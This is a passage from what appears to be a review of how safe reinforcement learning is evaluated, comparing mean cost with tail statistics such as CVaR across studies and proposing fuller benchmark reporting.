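Apart from ties, only WCSAC and ORAC, both trained with a tail fraction of 0.5, change order. They swap places on PointGoal1, where their means differ by 0.1 and their CVaR_0.5 values by 0.2, which is far too little to distinguish them. SAC-Lagrangian ranks last by every statistic. Ranking by CVaR_0.5 instead of the mean could not have changed this, because SAC-Lagrangian's mean is more than twice that of every other method.

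Switching from the mean to a tail statistic changes which methods meet the cost budget much more than it changes their ranking. On each task, four of the five methods have a mean episode cost within the budget of 10. Under CVaR_0.5, all four still meet the budget on PointGoal1, but only three do on PointButton1. Under CVaR_0.25, only ORAC trained at 0.25 meets it on PointGoal1, with a value that rounds to 10.0, and no method meets it on PointButton1.

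The order was just as stable when McCarthy and colleagues varied the number of cost-predicting networks. Eight versions of WCSAC and ORAC trained at 0.5 on PointButton1 rank in the same order by mean cost and CVaR_0.5, and ranking by CVaR_0.25 swaps only one pair. In CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC and ORAC also rank in the same order by mean cost and CVaR_0.05.

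Another of their tasks has a ranking reversal that does not depend on sampling. In a small maze, a short route to the goal passes a square where a guard may stand. The route costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, while a longer route always costs 4. If the guard appears in 10% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, slightly below the long route's 4. Its CVaR_0.05 is 20, five times the long route's.

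With a budget of 5, both routes meet the limit on mean cost. SAC-Lagrangian learned the short route in all ten runs, while ORAC learned the long route in eight of ten and WCSAC in three of ten. The maze results confirm that a ranking reversal can be real and can matter for the choice of policy, but the maze's designers chose the costs to produce a reversal.

### Why some rankings change more than others

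Counting pairs of methods on the same task gives a rough comparison of the studies. The table counts ties in mean cost as unchanged.

| Comparison | Tail statistic | Pairs | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming, five algorithms | CVaR_0.1 | 12 | 5 |
| Tetteh and Fleming, three methods | CVaR_0.1 | 24 | 6 |
| Hou and colleagues | CVaR_0.05 | 105 | 5 |
| McCarthy and colleagues, two navigation tasks | CVaR_0.5 | 20 | 1 |
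| McCarthy and colleagues, two navigation tasks | CVaR_0.25 | 20 | 1 |

The most likely explanation is how unevenly costs fall across episodes. Two methods with the same ratio of CVaR to mean can't swap ranks. In the results of McCarthy and colleagues, CVaR_0.5 is between 1.5 and 1.9 times the mean for every method, so it adds little information to the mean. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the ratio never exceeds 3.1, although it could be as high as 20. But the means on Goal1 range from 0.006 to 2.358, so most methods are too far apart to swap ranks.

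On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming found ratios between 2.3 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 7.3 for CPO, while the means differed by less than a factor of three. A tail statistic can reorder algorithms under these conditions. Hou and colleagues may also have missed some unevenness, because a 20-episode evaluation often misses an event that happens in one episode out of 50.

Differences between implementations can matter more than the choice of statistic. McCarthy and colleagues tested two versions of WCSAC that estimate the tail differently. Their mean costs on PointButton1 were 14.8 and 7.2, a larger gap than any between WCSAC and ORAC in the main results. Tetteh and Fleming measured a CVaR_0.1 of zero for all three of their WCSAC policies on HalfCheetah, whereas *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports significant violations by WCSAC on the same task. A ranking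 that includes WCSAC therefore reflects the particular version and settings tested.

### When every agent fails

Safety Gym's ranking rule places failing agents below compliant ones but does not order two agents that both fail. When the constraint is on mean cost, only CPO complies on PointGoal1, so the rule puts it first and leaves the other four algorithms unordered. If the constraint is instead a CVaR_0.1 of at most 25, all five fail and the rule gives no ranking. The same happens for every navigation task in both comparisons by Tetteh and Fleming.

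The rule could be extended to order failing agents by how far their CVaR_0.1 exceeds the budget, which would put TRPO-Lagrangian first on PointGoal1. Safety Gym's normalised violation could be adapted by replacing mean cost with CVaR_0.1 throughout. Dividing by PPO's excess does not affect the order within a task, but averaging across tasks would require unconstrained PPO's CVaR_0.1, which Tetteh and Fleming do not report. Ordering by excess would also separate TRPO-Lagrangian from SAC-Lagrangian based on 110 against 116, a difference that three runs each are too few to establish.

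## Reading tail cost together with return

A robot can keep its cost low by never attempting its task. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) points out that episodes in the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks start with the robot in a safe spot, so it can avoid cost by staying there. Unless a moving obstacle reached it, its return, its mean cost and its cost CVaR at every level would all be zero.

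Hou and colleagues report a similar case. On Goal1 with their artificial cost, WCSAC has the lowest CVaR_0.05 of the seven methods, 0.006 per step against a limit of 0.65. But its return is −0.01, while the other six methods earn between 10 and 25. Exceeding the sensor threshold even once would have added 0.01 to the cost rate of a 1,000-step episode, so the whole 0.006 must come from the small cost on actions. The robot was therefore using its motors without making progress towards the goal. CPPO's CVaR_0.05 is higher, at 0.053, but still far below the limit, and its return is 17.1. Hou and colleagues warn that WCSAC's result applies only to their own reproduction of the method under this cost, and they cannot tell what caused the failure.

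Tetteh and Fleming had a similar result with their version of WCSAC on Ant. All three policies are tail-safe, but their average return is −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC, which is also tail-safe in every run.

A policy that fails at the task can still have a high tail cost. The two-hazard policy on PointGoal1 has a return of −0.4 and a CVaR_0.1 of 116, even though it stays within budget in 94% of episodes.

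### Controllability at held return

Tetteh and Fleming use the term "held return" when they compare policies with similar mean returns on the same task. They call the tail controllable at held return, within a family of tested policies, if at least one tail-safe policy has a return comparable to that of a policy with a higher tail cost. HalfCheetah meets this definition. OQ-SAC has a CVaR_0.1 of 0 and a return of 2,868, which is 91% of PPO-Lagrangian's return of 3,146. PPO-Lagrangian has a CVaR_0.1 of 581.

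They set no numerical tolerance for "comparable", because reward scales differ between tasks. The definition also sets no minimum return. SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 has a return of −0.2 and a CVaR_0.1 of 475, so a stationary robot with zero return and zero cost would technically show that the tail is controllable there. Tetteh and Fleming clearly do not intend this. A researcher can rule it out by choosing a reference return R_ref and a fraction ρ in advance, and requiring

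CVaR_0.1 ≤ d and E[R] ≥ ρ × R_ref.

The reference return has to be achievable within the safety limit. Unconstrained PPO earns 7,014 on HalfCheetah, but the speed limit is about half of PPO's top speed, so an agent that obeys it can earn only roughly 3,500. OQ-SAC's 2,868 looks good against that reference, even though it is less than half of PPO's return.

A single successful policy is enough to show that a tail is controllable. If every tested policy fails, the tail might still be controllable with a different algorithm or longer training.

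### What episodes within budget earn

Tetteh and Fleming propose two diagnostics. One is the share of episodes within budget, p = P(C ≤ d), which is one minus the violation rate at d. The other is the average return in those episodes, E[R | C ≤ d]. Together they account for part of the mean return:

E[R] = p × E[R | C ≤ d] + (1 − p) × E[R | C > d].

The evaluation covers 200 episodes per task, using one OQ-SAC policy for each task. On HalfCheetah, every episode stayed within the cost budget, and the median return was 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% of episodes stayed within budget, with a median return of 2,962. That policy's returns are unusually high for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, where the five trained policies average only 1,617. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had returns near zero. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes combined a cost within budget with a high return.

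From these results, Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when policies can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high-return. This nearly restates what it means for a policy to succeed. A tail-safe policy must keep more than 90% of its episodes within budget, and if its mean return is also high, most of that return will normally come from those episodes. Any successful policy should therefore have high values of both diagnostics, and these values do not explain why it succeeded.

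The diagnostics are more informative for policies that fail. With eight hazards on PointGoal1, OQ-SAC kept only 34% of episodes within budget, and these averaged a return of 27.7. The formula gives 26.3 for the other episodes, so the policy earned no more when it broke the budget. With sixteen hazards, the episodes within budget averaged 4.9 and the others about 10. The eight-hazard results show that episodes can be both safe and high-return, but these may be the episodes whose layouts left a clear path to the goals. If so, their return would not show what a safe policy could earn in the harder layouts.

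### Four ways to tighten the constraint

All the standard algorithms in the ranking comparison failed the tail test on navigation tasks, so Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints. They trained 38 different configurations with one seed each, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1.

Feasibility gating accounts for 13 runs, all on PointGoal1. It uses a critic, V_h, that predicts whether a violation is coming. The critic's training target is the larger of the current violation signal, which is 0 or 1, and the discounted prediction for the next state. If the first violation is k steps away, V_h is therefore about γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. In some configurations, the policy maximises return wherever V_h predicts that it can stay safe, and minimises V_h everywhere else. Others use V_h in a Lagrangian penalty. But the target is already at its maximum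 of 1 while the robot is inside a hazard, so V_h doesn't distinguish a robot that is about to leave from one that will stay for 400 steps.

Four more PointGoal1 runs made the remaining budget part of the state, following the earlier method Sauté RL. The agent observes a number z that starts at 1 and falls by c_t/d at each step. After ten unsafe steps with a budget of 25, for example, z is 0.6. Once z drops below zero, a penalty replaces the task reward. The policy can therefore become more careful as the budget runs out. But once the budget is gone, the penalty applies whether or not the robot incurs more cost, so it gives no incentive to keep an episode's cost from growing from 30 to 400.

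The tail-driven Lagrangian (eight runs on PointGoal1 and four on PointButton1) changes only how SAC-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier. It replaces mean cost with either the CVaR_0.1 of cost over the ten most recent training episodes or their mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In one variant, about a quarter of each training batch comes from the tenth of stored steps with the highest cost. The critic still predicts only average future cost, so the multiplier can penalize all predicted cost more heavily, but it can't specifically penalize actions that have a low average cost and a small chance of a very high one.

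The quantile-critic family, with four runs on PointGoal1 and five on PointButton1, addresses this by predicting 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action. The policy's penalty is the average of the highest quantiles, and the multiplier again follows the CVaR_0.1 of recent episodes. In principle, the policy can then avoid specific risky actions and still earn reward elsewhere.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the return and CVaR_0.1 of 17 trained policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, and none is tail-safe. As the penalty gets stronger, return falls towards zero, but CVaR_0.1 stays above about 130 and often rises. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with a multiplier near zero keep a high return, and their mean costs are far above the budget. On PointButton1, return stays near zero at every setting, and CVaR_0.1 is between 200 and 420.

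The heavily penalised policies lose return without gaining a safe tail, so they are not trading return for safety. Ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian does better on both measures, with a return of 25.7 and a CVaR_0.1 of 110 on PointGoal1. A stationary robot would match the penalised policies' return and incur no cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise risk selectively, but they note that the experiment does not isolate a cause. Hazard placement alone seems unlikely to explain the result, since the training methods missed a safe policy as simple as standing still.

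### Tail control in locomotion

Results on the velocity tasks are much better. The table shows the average return of four methods and whether every training run produced a tail-safe policy.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 (yes) | 3,255 (no) | 3,146 (no) | 2,756 (yes) |
| Hopper | 877 (yes) | 1,164 (no) | 517 (no) | 1,016 (no) |
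| Ant | 2,656 (yes) | 2,909 (yes) | 171 (no) | −683 (yes) |
| Walker2d | 1,617 (four of five runs) | 1,273 (yes) | 551 (no) | 481 (no) |

OQ-SAC passes on three of the four tasks and narrowly fails on the fourth, Walker2d. SAC-Lagrangian, which targets only mean cost, passes on Ant with a higher return than OQ-SAC.

OQ-SAC combines a tail penalty with optimistic exploration. Three networks predict future reward, and three others predict 16 quantiles of future cost. The policy's penalty is the average of the top four quantiles, which corresponds to a predicted CVaR_0.25. As in ORAC, the method shifts each action slightly towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost during data collection. The reward estimate is the average prediction plus two standard deviations across the networks, and the cost estimate is the average prediction minus one standard deviation. Tetteh and Fleming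 evaluate the finished policy without this shift.

They removed each component in turn on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with three runs per variant:

| Variant | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 ± 46 | 877 ± 556 | 1.0 |
| Penalty on mean cost | 2,948 ± 28 | 1,246 ± 398 | 0.5 |
| No action shift | 2,908 ± 32 | 1,162 ± 398 | 5.4 |

Every policy is tail-safe, and CVaR_0.1 on HalfCheetah is zero for all three variants. Neither the tail penalty nor the action shift is necessary on these tasks. Full OQ-SAC has the lowest return on Hopper, but its gap to the mean-cost variant is less than one standard error. The HalfCheetah returns aren't comparable because full OQ-SAC had half as much training as the other two variants.

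Tetteh and Fleming did not remove both components at once. All three variants also draw a quarter of each training batch from the costliest tenth of stored steps and keep the penalty weight λ fixed. Either feature could be responsible for the safe tails. They fixed λ after trying an adjustable one in a single run on Ant. The return in that run was 2,715 partway through training but −628 for the final policy. The final policy's CVaR_0.1 was 6.1, so by tail cost alone it would have counted as a success.

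Lowering the mean budget during training produced some tail-safe policies in Tetteh and Fleming's single-seed test, but the loss in return varied. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian's highest-return tail-safe policy earned 1,693 with a budget of 10, which is 59% of OQ-SAC's return. On Hopper, a budget of 5 gave tail-safe policies with returns of 1,000 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1,319 for PPO-Lagrangian. The PPO-Lagrangian return is higher than any average on that task in the two tables above. The comparison includes no navigation tasks.

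### Is the task or the method at fault?

The navigation failures may have occurred because no policy in these tasks can be tail-safe and also earn a high return, or because such policies exist but the tested methods didn't find them.

The hazard-count experiment offers some support for the first explanation, since tail cost rises as the number of hazards increases from one to four to eight, while return barely changes. But even the policy trained with a single hazard fails the tail test, and a robot should nearly always be able to drive around one circle. All the policies in this experiment used the same λ, so a stronger penalty might have been enough in the easier settings.

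McCarthy and colleagues came much closer to tail control on their shorter version of PointGoal1. ORAC trained at 0.25 just about meets the budget of 10 on CVaR_0.25 and has a return of 32.8. SAC-Lagrangian's return is only slightly higher, at 35.1, and its CVaR_0.25 is three times the budget. The worst tenth of ORAC's episodes could still average well over the budget, since a CVaR_0.25 of 10 allows a CVaR_0.1 of up to 25. OQ-SAC is adapted from ORAC, so its failure on navigation may be partly due to differences between the two experiments. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps instead of one million, used more cost networks and let λ adjust. They also made each simulated step cover more time, which may have made the task easier to learn.

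Huang and colleagues provide further evidence that safe, high-return behaviour exists. Their SafeDreamer agent learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations, rewards and costs, and uses it to plan or to train its policy on imagined episodes. On camera-based versions of PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matches the return of DreamerV3, a similar agent without a cost limit, at nearly zero mean cost. If the true mean is at most 2.5, CVaR_0.1 cannot exceed 25. But they reported no tail statistic, and each evaluation used 50 episodes, ten from each of five training runs, which could easily miss a rare costly one.

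PointPush1 is a special case because the task is hard to learn even without a cost limit. According to Huang and colleagues, the robot does best by wedging its head into a gap in the box and pushing. Even unconstrained PPO has a return of only 0.8 in the Safety-Gymnasium results. The near-zero returns of the constrained algorithms on PointPush1 are therefore weak evidence that the cost limit caused them to fail.

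A method that is too cautious while learning can miss a policy that is both safe and successful. In the guarded maze, the long route to the goal is always within budget, but McCarthy and colleagues saw WCSAC agents get stuck and take neither route, which they attribute to the agents overestimating the long route's cost. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, WCSAC found the long route in six of ten runs and ORAC in all ten.

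Together, these results make the second explanation more likely for PointGoal1. The question is more open for PointGoal2 and the Button tasks, which have more obstacles or moving ones.

Tetteh and Fleming caution that their comparison cannot explain the difference between locomotion and navigation, because the type of task and the structure of its costs change together. They achieved tail control on all of the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks. In locomotion, the agent can obey the limit in every episode by moving a little more slowly, while in navigation it has to find a new safe route in each layout.

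Two results from other researchers partly separate these factors. In the version of Goal1 used by Hou and colleagues, the robot still navigates, but hazards add no cost. There, CPPO keeps its tail cost well within the limit and earns 91% of the return of PPO-Lagrangian, whose tail cost is about three times the limit. Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the robot has to avoid barriers on a racetrack and starts each episode at one of seven checkpoints. SafeDreamer earned a return of 25.3, compared with 32.2 for DreamerV3. Its mean cost was 0.43, so its measured CVaR_0.1 can be at most 4.3. Tail cost can therefore be controlled in at least some navigation tasks. Training the same algorithms on PointGoal1 with one fixed layout would test directly whether the changing layouts are the obstacle.

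## What a benchmark report should contain

Many comparisons of tail cost remain undecided because researchers recorded every episode's cost but published only averages. A fuller report would need few extra experiments. It would list several statistics for each training run, describe the evaluation in enough detail to repeat it, and include a file of the episode costs.

### Earlier proposals and their adoption

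In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Jordan, Chandak and colleagues blamed inconsistent published results on flawed evaluation metrics. Chan and colleagues had recently proposed a standard set of reliability measures, with software to compute them, for variation within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a finished policy. For each kind of variation, they use the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and CVaR, which covers the bad results outside that range.

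In one study, researchers trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks. Soft actor-critic and TD3 had the best median return during training, but their final policies did relatively poorly on both measures of variation between episodes.

All these measures apply to return, and two of the recommended steps would not work well for cost. Chan and colleagues divide variation between episodes by the policy's median performance, but the median episode cost is zero for any policy that incurs cost in fewer than half its episodes. They also convert results to ranks before averaging over tasks, and ranks do not show whether any algorithm stayed within budget.

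Later studies have adopted parts of the set. *A2Perf* (2025), a benchmark for autonomous agents, includes CVaR over 100 episodes of a trained policy. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, uses the measures of performance drops during training but combines them with its own metrics in a single ranking. The measure closest to tail cost is in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, which calculates CVaR_0.05 for the number of compromised machines in a simulated network that agents defend. This number measures harm separately from the reward. Each of the 25 policies is run for 1,000 episodes, so each policy's tail contains 50 episodes.

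Recommendations in neighbouring fields are similar. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting at least task success, constraint violations, violation severity, efficiency and variability across seeds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst result, CVaR_0.2 and the share of runs above a threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises adding worst-case and CVaR figures for safety-critical tasks. However, its CVaR formula is the conditional average, which can be far below the true CVaR when many episodes have the same cost.

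Constrained reinforcement learning research has mostly continued to use the mean to measure safety. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an agent as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a suite of power-system tasks, gives bootstrap intervals for operating cost and profit, but only average rates for overloads and voltage violations.

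*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) requires every step to be safe instead of limiting an average. It reports 100% safety for its method on lane-keeping and quadrotor flight.

### Statistics for each training run

For each training run, a report should list:

- the average return
- the mean episode cost
- the share of episodes above the budget
- the share above a severe threshold, such as 250
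- the 95% cost quantile
- CVaR_0.1
- the highest episode cost
- the average return in episodes within the budget.

Researchers should choose the severe threshold before they see any results. Fan and colleagues take their thresholds from physical references, safety standards, hardware limits or earlier benchmarks, never from the policies under test. There is a precedent for a threshold of 250, which Tetteh and Fleming used in their counts.

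Two policies can differ on any one of the six cost statistics and match on the other five. The table gives such a pair for each statistic. Each policy runs for 100 episodes, and episodes not listed have zero cost.

| Statistic | Costs of first policy | Costs of second policy | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 in every episode | 20 in ten | 20 and 2 |
| Share above 25 | 100 in ten, 20 in ninety | 100 in ten, 30 in sixty | 10% and 70% |
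| Share above 250 | 1,000 in one, 200 in four, 40 in five | 1,000 in one, 300 in two, 100 in two, 40 in five | 1% and 3% |
| 95% quantile | 200 in five, 40 in five | 200 in one, 120 in five, 100 in four | 40 and 120 |
| CVaR_0.1 | 200 in five, 40 in five | 200 in one, 40 in nine, 8 in eighty | 120 and 56 |
| Highest cost | 400 in five | 988 in one, 253 in four | 400 and 988 |

A report should include both the average return, which reveals policies that stay safe by doing nothing, and the average return over episodes that stay within the cost budget, which reveals policies that earn reward only when they exceed it. For example, a policy might earn 0 in the half of its episodes that stay within budget and 20 in the other half. Its average return of 10 would look like partial success, even though it earned nothing in its safe episodes.

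A benchmark report should give 95% confidence intervals for the rates, the mean and CVaR_0.1. The highest observed cost has no useful interval and tends to rise with the number of episodes, so researchers should compare highest costs only between tests with the same number of episodes.

The report should give the number of runs that pass each criterion, for example "five of five on mean cost, two of five on CVaR_0.1". An average over runs can't distinguish one failed run from a moderate problem in all of them.

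### Details to disclose

Two laboratories can test the same policy and get different costs if their procedures differ. A report should therefore state:

- What adds cost at each step, how different kinds of cost combine, and which software version supplies the thresholds.
- The maximum episode length and what can end an episode early. A Hopper policy that falls over immediately may incur little cost simply because the episode stops.
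- The number of training runs and of evaluation episodes per run, including any runs that crashed or that the researchers left out.
- Whether the evaluation uses the final policy or one selected during training.
- Whether the policy takes its mean action or samples actions at random.
- The evaluation seeds, and whether every algorithm faced the same ones.
- Whether costs are discounted, and whether α is the size of the tail or the confidence level.
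- Whether the researchers averaged the runs' statistics or pooled their episodes, and what each ± figure means.
- How many settings the researchers tried for each method, and on which seeds.

Tetteh and Fleming disclose most of these, including their software versions and the seed of each evaluation episode (1000 + i for episode i). But in their comparison of five algorithms, the number of "available" runs per entry varies from one to four, and a reader would want to know how many runs they started.

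Policy selection can matter more than the difference between algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published result for CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, was its maximum score from evaluations during training, while the results for other algorithms were their final scores. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, by its maximum, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Seeds do not always make an evaluation repeatable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) discloses that the supplied seed does not control the starting state in some of its environments. It also discloses that its seeds for MetaDrive, a driving simulator, select scenarios from the training pool, so the test does not cover unfamiliar ones. In five paired reruns of training on another task, returns differed by up to 47%, and in four of the pairs costs differed by more than a factor of two at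 some point.

### Releasing every episode's cost

No fixed list of statistics will suit every reader. If researchers publish the return and cost of each episode, with its training run and evaluation seed, anyone can calculate CVaR at another level, apply another threshold, pool the runs or compare two algorithms layout by layout.

The files would be small. The eight-task comparison by Tetteh and Fleming has 74 training runs and 7,400 evaluation episodes, few enough to fit in a spreadsheet. Storing the cost of every step as one byte would take at most 7.4 megabytes. Readers could then also find the longest run of unsafe steps, which can't be calculated from episode totals.

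Researchers can't always recover these numbers later. When Tetteh and Fleming plotted their archived training runs, they had to use mean cost for one group because the OmniSafe logs did not contain the episode costs needed for CVaR. Their release plan covers code, launch scripts and saved configurations, so readers who want the episode costs may have to repeat the experiment. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* includes a promise to release its evaluation data once the paper is accepted.

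Raw data would also help readers resolve apparent errors. To check that its method is stable, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares averages over three seeds with averages over six, which include the original three. On DroneCircle, normalised cost is 0.23 with three seeds and 0.02 with six. Costs cannot be negative, so adding three seeds cannot bring the average below half its original value, or about 0.115. The CarCircle figures, 0.11 and 0.04, have the same problem. Perhaps the researchers retrained or re-evaluated the first three policies, but readers can't tell from the averages.

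### An example: CPO on PointGoal1

Tetteh and Fleming publish three results for CPO on PointGoal1: a return of 2.9, a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR_0.1 of 139. Each is an average over three runs of 100 episodes. The table shows the parts of the proposed report that can be filled in from these figures.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Average return | 2.9 |
| Mean cost | 19 |
| Share of episodes above 25 | Between 1% and 32% |
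| Share of episodes above 250 | Between 0% and 7% |
| 95% quantile, averaged over runs | Between 5 and 232 |
| CVaR_0.1, averaged over runs | 139 |
| Highest cost in 300 episodes | Between 139 and 1,000 |
| Return in episodes within budget | Unknown |
| 95% intervals | Unknown |
| Runs with mean cost within 25 | One, two or three |
| Runs with CVaR_0.1 within 25 | None, one or two |
| Any statistic for a single run | Unknown |

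The ranges follow from the cost totals. The 300 episodes have a total cost of about 5,700, and the worst ten from each run account for about 4,170 of it. The remaining 1,530 is enough for 58 of the other episodes to exceed the budget of 25 with a cost of 26 each, or 65 if the published figures were rounded in the most favourable direction. All 30 of the worst episodes could also exceed the budget, so at most 95 of the 300 episodes, or 32%, were over it. At the other extreme, four episodes with costs of nearly 900 each could account for most of the 4,170, and no other episode would need to exceed 25.

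CPO might therefore go over budget in almost a third of episodes or in about one in 75. These are different safety problems that call for different remedies. Tetteh and Fleming calculated their averages from the episode totals, so a list of 300 costs and returns would be enough to replace every range and every "unknown" in the table.

### The price of a larger evaluation

An evaluation of 100 episodes with 1,000 steps each uses 100,000 simulated steps, a tenth of a one-million-step training run. The last column of the table assumes Safety-Gymnasium's top speed, which ranges from 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second depending on the task. Tomilin and colleagues measured these speeds with many copies of the simulator running in parallel.

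| Episodes per policy | Simulated steps | Share of a one-million-step training run | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 10% | 5 to 33 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 100% | 50 seconds to 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 3 million | 300% | 2.5 to 17 minutes |

An evaluation step takes less computation than a training step because it needs no learning updates, though running the policy network still adds some time. Evaluation also adds proportionally less computation when training is longer. For a policy trained for ten million steps, 3,000 evaluation episodes add 30% to the number of simulated steps. On CRAX, which reaches about a million steps per second on its Point Goal task, these episodes would take about three seconds.

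Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between more episodes and more training runs. Five training runs of a million steps, with 3,000 evaluation episodes each, use 20 million steps. The same number of steps covers 18 runs with 100 episodes each, although the extra learning updates take more compute. More runs are better for a claim about an algorithm, and more episodes for a claim about one policy that somebody intends to use.

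On the easiest level of CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores. These figures are for average scores, and estimating how often training fails takes more runs.

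### Objections to fuller reporting

With eight statistics for each run, authors can emphasise whichever one favours their method. Chan and colleagues kept the number of adjustable parameters in their measures low for a similar reason. A researcher who ran six independent tests at the 5% level on two equally good algorithms would have a 26% chance of finding at least one false difference. Cost statistics are correlated, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

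The remedy is to fix one primary statistic before the experiment and treat the others as supporting detail. *PowerZooJax* names a primary metric for each task and tests for differences on that metric alone. For safe reinforcement learning, a sensible choice would be CVaR_0.1 averaged over runs, with a minimum return that a policy must reach to qualify. Ideally, a benchmark's maintainers would make this choice, because the author of a new method has an interest in the outcome. Studies that compare many pairs of algorithms also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Chan and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant.

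Another objection is that α = 0.1 and a threshold of 250 are arbitrary. They are, and the answer is to print the whole cost distribution as a curve of P(C > k) against k, with one line for each training run. Readers can take the violation rate at any threshold directly from the curve, and the quantiles by reading it the other way. The area under the curve is the mean cost. CVaR also follows from it:

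CVaR_α = q + (1/α) × ∫ P(C > k) dk, with k running from q upwards,

where q is the 1 − α quantile. Agarwal and colleagues recommend similar curves for scores, but combine several tasks in one plot. Costs need a separate plot for each task, because a unit of cost can mean different things in different tasks.

If one policy's curve is never above another's, that policy is at least as safe by every violation rate, every quantile and CVaR at every level, so the choice of α cannot reverse their order. If the curves cross, the choice matters. For example, suppose one policy costs 40 in half its episodes, another costs 1,000 in 2% of them, and both cost zero otherwise. Their curves cross at 40, so the second policy has the lower violation rate at thresholds below 40 and the higher rate from 40 up to 1,000. With 100 episodes, each curve moves in steps of one percentage point and cannot be used to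 reliably estimate how often rarer events occur.

The most serious objection is that researchers will tune their methods to the new statistic. They already tune to mean cost, as Gronauer did when he published the highest-return setting that met the limit. A violation rate would be a poor target because a method could stay under a severe threshold of 250 with episodes that cost 249. CVaR_0.1 is harder to exploit because it falls only when the worst episodes cost less. A method could still reduce it by abandoning the task or ending episodes early, so a report also needs the return and the rules for ending an episode.

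Tuning on the evaluation episodes would be harder to detect. With 100 fixed layouts, CVaR_0.1 depends on only ten episodes. A researcher who tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the lowest CVaR_0.1 may have found a policy that happens to handle those few layouts well. Maintainers could publish one set of seeds for development and hold back another for final results. If seeds don't control an environment's starting states, maintainers would have to store those states instead.
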